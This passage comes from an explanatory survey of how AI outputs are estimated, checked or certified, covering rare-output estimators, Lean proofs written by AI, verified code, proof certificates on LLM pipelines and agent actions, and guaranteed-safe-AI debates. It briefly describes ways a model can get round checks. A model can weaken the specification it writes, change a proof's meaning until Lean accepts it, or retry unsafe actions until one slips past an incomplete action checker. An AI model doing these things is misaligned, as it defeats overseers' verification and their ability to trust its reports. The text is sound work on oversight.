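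In Wu and Hilton's tests, both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. They also report that importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens because the search finds no prompt that produces them.

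Their own method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the samples pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on through six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At each threshold, the program discards the samples that fail and generates new ones near those that passed. The samples are internal vectors drawn from a fitted distribution, so errors in the fit lead to errors in the estimate.

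The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the method that assumes independence could do better because it tended to overestimate. A method that tends to overestimate on tested tokens can still underestimate for the next one, so an operator who prefers high estimates for safety has no guarantee of getting one.

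Nazeri and colleagues mention two other estimators and point out that neither has a guarantee of accuracy. Jones and colleagues (2025) sample prompts from datasets, while Angell and colleagues (2026) use unsafe versions of a model to reach rare outputs with fewer samples.

A bound limits the error in a known direction, and a confidence interval does so with a stated probability. An estimate may be very accurate without doing either. However, an unbiased estimate that is never negative does give a weak lower limit. Its average equals the true probability, so it can be more than 20 times too high at most 5% of the time, which means the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate with 95% confidence. No similar rule gives an upper limit, because an estimate of zero may only mean that the search missed the prompts that lead to the forbidden output.

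## Machine-checked answers: certifying the output instead of the model

For some tasks, a computer can check each of a language model's answers, so nobody needs to know how often the model is wrong. The model supplies an answer with a certificate, and a small trusted program, the checker, accepts or rejects it. To show that 2,047 isn't prime, for example, a model only has to output 23 and 89, and the checker multiplies them. The economic dispatch system that returns a schedule only when its duality gap is small works the same way. Nobody has to prove anything about the model, so its size and architecture don't matter.

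### Proofs in Lean

Machine-checked answers are most developed in mathematics, mostly through Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean treats a proof of "P implies Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If f is such a function and g is a proof of "Q implies R", then applying f and then g proves "P implies R". Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, only has to confirm that f produces the kind of proof that g accepts. Long proofs consist of many steps like this.

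Until recently, people had to write these proofs by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines generated in 11 days.

Checking a proof of that size takes a powerful computer. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, but the code compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

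An almost finished proof does not certify its theorem. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a computer scientist who believed he had solved a major problem because Lean reported only a few errors. Changing the theorem to repair its proof leaves the original theorem unproved, whereas a programmer can often repair a program by changing what it does.

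### What the checker guaranteed about the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some c > 0, shows how the work divides between the checker and people. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

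2^O(n·log log n/√log n)

The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, which is supported only by a written argument. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, gives the Lean bound as the same expression with log log n squared. Either exponent, divided by n, tends to zero as n grows, so either bound refutes the hypothesis.

The kernel guarantees that the formal theorem follows from its definitions and Lean's axioms. People still have to confirm that the definitions describe ordinary 3-SAT and an ordinary computer. If the definition of a computer allowed it to multiply and divide whole numbers of any length in a single step, it could solve 3-SAT in a polynomial number of steps. The theorem would then be true and the kernel would accept a proof of it, but the theorem would not show that real computers can solve 3-SAT in polynomial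 time.

Getting these definitions right takes a lot of formal detail. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a classic result whose proof comes down to one formula. His earlier account of the proof didn't mention that a computer can evaluate the formula in polynomial time, because this is obvious on paper. That step is very complicated in Lean, which requires a proof of how long the calculation takes on a precisely defined machine.

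The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that the version of the algorithm that attains the paper's bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so a correct proof of it does not imply a speedup on any formula that anyone will ever solve.

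Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also has a Lean proof. According to its page, the text is mainly AI-generated and humans understand "some parts" of it. AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, with no mechanical check that the two match, according to the company's paper as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

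That comparison matters to a reader who wants to reuse a step from the written argument, because a valid Lean proof of the theorem doesn't guarantee that the written step is correct. A reader who only needs to know that the theorem is true needs just a correct formal statement and any valid proof of it, even if the written argument has a hole. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) warns that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning until Lean accepts it. The paper shows that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one.

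### Misstated theorems and a bug in the kernel

Xena gives an example of a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone tried to fix the statement but accidentally required a, b and c to be less than zero, the theorem would be trivially true, because no natural numbers meet that condition, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

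Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. In 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its AI-written mathematics papers. Xena reports that the code for about 38 of them (13%) doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

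Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, which no human is known to have checked carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is the proof itself. A wrongly defined group would probably have made the classification false, and then no valid proof could exist. This reasoning doesn't cover errors that make a theorem trivial rather than false.

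The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes a file with the theorem statements but no proofs. The tool then builds the submitted proofs in an isolated environment, confirms that they prove exactly those statements with no extra axioms, and can check them with several independently written kernels.

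Even machine checking can fail. In July, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement, true or false, past Lean's kernel, even when comparator was used. An independent kernel didn't have this bug, but it had a separate one that an attacker could have exploited at the same time. Still, people can examine and repair a small checker much more easily than a language model.

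### Software with proofs

A program can carry the same kind of certificate. Someone writes a formal specification of what the program must do, and a checker confirms a proof that the program meets it for every input. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language with a highly automated checker, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Models have become much better at Lean since then, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows.

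The specification is harder to check than the proof, because there is nothing formal to compare it with. In *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), models had to write specifications as well as code and proofs, and the best model got the specification right on only about half of the 189 tasks.

Such errors can be easy to miss. For example, if the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A model that is allowed to write the specification as well as the program can weaken the specification when it has trouble proving the program correct.

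### Certificates around a language model

Most uses of language models involve no theorem, so *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) certifies the calculations around a model, at the points where its output becomes structured data. Koomullil places the language model, and other trained models that interpret text, below a "trust boundary". Lean code above the boundary takes their outputs as given and checks stated properties of them.

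One certificate checks an answer against retrieved documents. A model splits the answer into separate claims, and another checks whether the documents support or contradict each one. Lean code adds up the weight of the contradicted claims and blocks the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. This is meant to catch, for example, a medical recommendation that scores 95% for support even though a drug label in the retrieved documents contradicts one of its claims. The threshold has to be low, because one dangerously wrong claim among twenty equally weighted ones makes the contradicted weight only 5%. The system can also release the set of claims with the greatest total weight that passes the check, instead of blocking the whole answer.

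A second certificate measures how far rewording a text moves its embedding, the vector that a search system uses to represent the text. The certificate covers only a finite list of rewordings.

A third covers an agent's actions. The model proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and the action runs only if the Lean code confirms that its preconditions hold.

The design also includes a formula for how large a change a chain of components can tolerate. Each component i has a margin mᵢ, the largest change in its input that leaves its decision the same, and a gain gᵢ, the most by which it can multiply a change. The tolerance of the whole chain is

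B = the smallest value, over all i, of mᵢ/(g₁·g₂·…·gᵢ₋₁)

Suppose three components have margins of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the first two have gains of 2 and 3. The first tolerates an initial change of 0.6, the second 0.8/2 = 0.4, and the third 0.9/(2 × 3) = 0.15. The chain therefore tolerates an initial change of only 0.15, although every margin is at least four times as large. Long pipelines will usually have very small tolerances unless most gains are below 1.

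Koomullil tested all three certificates in pilot studies:

| Certificate | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against documents | Contradictions inserted into question-answering data | Caught 100% and wrongly blocked 6.4%; a similarity score had to wrongly block 26.6% to catch them all |
| Stability under rewording | Short adversarial queries and long paragraphs | Required condition held for 20–30% of the queries and 98–100% of the paragraphs |
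| Agent actions | Unsafe actions inserted into a test file system | Blocked 67%, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns |

The 100% comes from the fifth version of the test, after revisions to the hypotheses, so it needs confirmation on other data. The agent result is more informative. The check wrongly blocked none of the legitimate deletions, but it let through a third of the unsafe actions. Those actions met every condition in the Lean code, but the conditions were incomplete, so a better proof would not have blocked any of them. Koomullil had set a target of 95% and used the log of missed actions to identify which conditions to extend.

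When the check's conditions are incomplete, repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe action will pass. If a third of unsafe actions pass, and an agent tries three different ones with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The chance could be higher if the agent learns from each rejection. A system that checks actions this way should therefore stop after a few rejections and call a person.

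The checks above the boundary also depend on the models below it. If the judging model misses a contradiction, the Lean code computes a correct sum from wrong numbers. The code states these dependencies as assumptions, so an auditor can list them, but it does not guarantee that they hold. Koomullil notes that the system cannot catch errors that match a corrupted set of documents.

### A language model that writes certifiable networks

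A language model can also produce a small neural network as its answer, and a verifier can then certify that network. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that a model wrote from plain-language descriptions, without training data. The model writes a short Python program that sets every weight.

They certified 12 of 15 such networks as exact on every input in a stated domain. One of the 12, which gives the day of the week for a date, first had to be corrected because it was off by one day for every date. The model had used 4 instead of 5 for a constant. Of the other three networks, one calculated tax and was provably within $1.90 of the correct amount, and two did tasks on noisy data that have no exact answer. The table shows some of the certified networks.

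| Task | Inputs covered | Method of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic and logic | 327,680 | Run every input | 4.5 s |
| Routing internet addresses | 4.3 billion | Run 1,048,576 patterns that cover them all | 23 s |
| Validating card numbers | 10¹⁶ | Track 145 possible totals | 0.1 s |
| Detecting check in chess | All boards meeting basic rules | Logic solver, one proof per king position | 63 s |
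| Shortest path in a graph | All graphs with edge lengths 1 to 5 | Check one update rule, then use induction | 2 s |

The card-number proof takes little computing because it can consider the possible totals rather than every possible card number. A standard check digit test turns each of the 16 digits into a number from 0 to 9, adds these numbers, and checks whether the total is a multiple of 10. The total lies between 0 and 144, so there are only 145 possibilities. An ordinary trained network has no such simple structure for a proof to use.

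The proofs also cover the arithmetic of the deployed network, which the verifiers in the section on image classifiers did not. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, exactly. If a network's weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in every sum add up to no more than 2²⁴, then no addition is rounded. The order of the additions therefore doesn't affect the result, so a hidden trap that depends on that order can't work. The same argument covers weights that are short binary fractions, such as 0.25. The argument fails if someone runs the network in 16-bit arithmetic to save time.

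The certificates also revealed an error that testing had missed. The shortest-path network passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but its proof shows that it is exact only up to a distance of 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything farther. On a path with edges of length 5, Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly predicted that the first error would come at step 820, where the distance is 4,100. They also created faulty networks by changing single weights at random. The proofs caught all 567 faults, including 42 that tests on 20,000 random inputs missed.

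In a test of the method on new problems, Claude Opus 5.5 received 30 generated descriptions with random details, each in a new session with one attempt allowed. Twenty-five of the resulting networks were certifiably exact. The other five, all for tax schedules, were within $0.11 of the correct tax at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million, but only one had a proof that it was always within $1. An open model with 27 billion parameters passed 23 of the 30 under the same rules.

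Ordinary code can do everything these networks do, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that a program is simpler for a rule on its own. A written network is useful where the hardware runs only networks, or as an exact part of a larger trained system. The method needs a precise rule, so it can't produce a network that recognizes cats. It also doesn't check whether the rule is current, so it can certify a network for an outdated tax schedule.

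### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to powerful AI systems that act in the world. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

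Several of the cases above fit this description on a small scale. In AC dispatch, the world model is the power flow equations, the specification is the limits on generators, voltages and lines, and the verifier is α,β-CROWN. In collision avoidance, the world model contains two aircraft, one of which flies straight at constant speed.

The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for most of the harms people worry about. Engineers can calculate the current in a line, but no equations predict whether a newly designed molecule will injure someone or whether a persuasive message will lead its reader to hurt somebody. Koomullil leaves this problem out, on the grounds that proving an answer correct about the real world "requires a formalization of the world".

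The objection can be put in numbers. Whatever the verifier proves, the chance of harm is at most

(chance that the world model is wrong) + (proved chance of harm if it is right)

If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model it relies on leaves out something important, the overall bound is only about 1%. Improving the proof won't lower that bound, and the 1% is itself a judgement that hasn't been proved.

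Proponents reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete or precise. It can leave quantities uncertain, as long as the outcomes it allows include the one that happens. AI systems could also help people write and test such models. This reply works best for a narrow task with known physics, where engineers can use wide but realistic ranges. In open-ended settings, wider ranges make the proof harder, much as a relaxation gap does. Letting the intruder in the collision-avoidance case turn in any direction at any time would make the model more realistic, but in some encounters no advisory would be provably safe, and a system that accepted only proven advisories would have none to give the pilot.

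By late 2026, the three parts had advanced at very different speeds. AI systems were writing proofs millions of lines long that independent kernels could check. People still had to read the specifications, as the misstated theorems and missed file actions show. World models had advanced least. The agent check comes closest to applying the full framework to a language model, but it covers only a test file system.

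### Which decisions suit this approach

Checking has to be much faster than deciding. Suppose the usual method takes time s, a model's proposal and its check together take time t, and the checker accepts a share a of proposals. If every rejected case goes to the usual method, the average time is t + (1 − a)·s. This saves time only if t is less than a·s. For example, if the usual method takes 60 seconds, the proposal and check take 0.1 seconds, and the checker accepts 90% of proposals, the average is 6.1 seconds. Making the model a thousand times faster would barely help, because nearly all of that time is spent running the usual method on the 10% of cases that were rejected.

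Certifying outputs also requires a safe fallback, and someone must be able to write the harm as a formula or a rule.

| Decision | Cheap to check? | Fallback | Can the harm be written down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule for power plants | Yes | Conventional solver | Yes, as cost and overloads |
| Proof of a theorem | Yes, once people have confirmed the statement | Leave the problem open | Yes, a false theorem |
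| Deleting a file | Yes | Ask the owner | Partly: rules can protect folders, but not a file the owner forgot to mention |
| Collision advisory | One advisory, yes; a whole encounter, no | Stored table, with its own errors | Yes, as a distance |
| Medical recommendation | Only against documents | A clinician, if available | Partly |
| Persuasive message | No | Don't send it | No |

The fallback deserves the most scrutiny because its quality can change with circumstances. Refusing to delete a file causes a delay of a few minutes at most. Withholding a medical recommendation may be harmless in a hospital but dangerous where there is no doctor. Aircraft keep moving while the system looks for an advisory it can prove safe, so rejecting every proposal amounts to advising the pilot to fly straight on.
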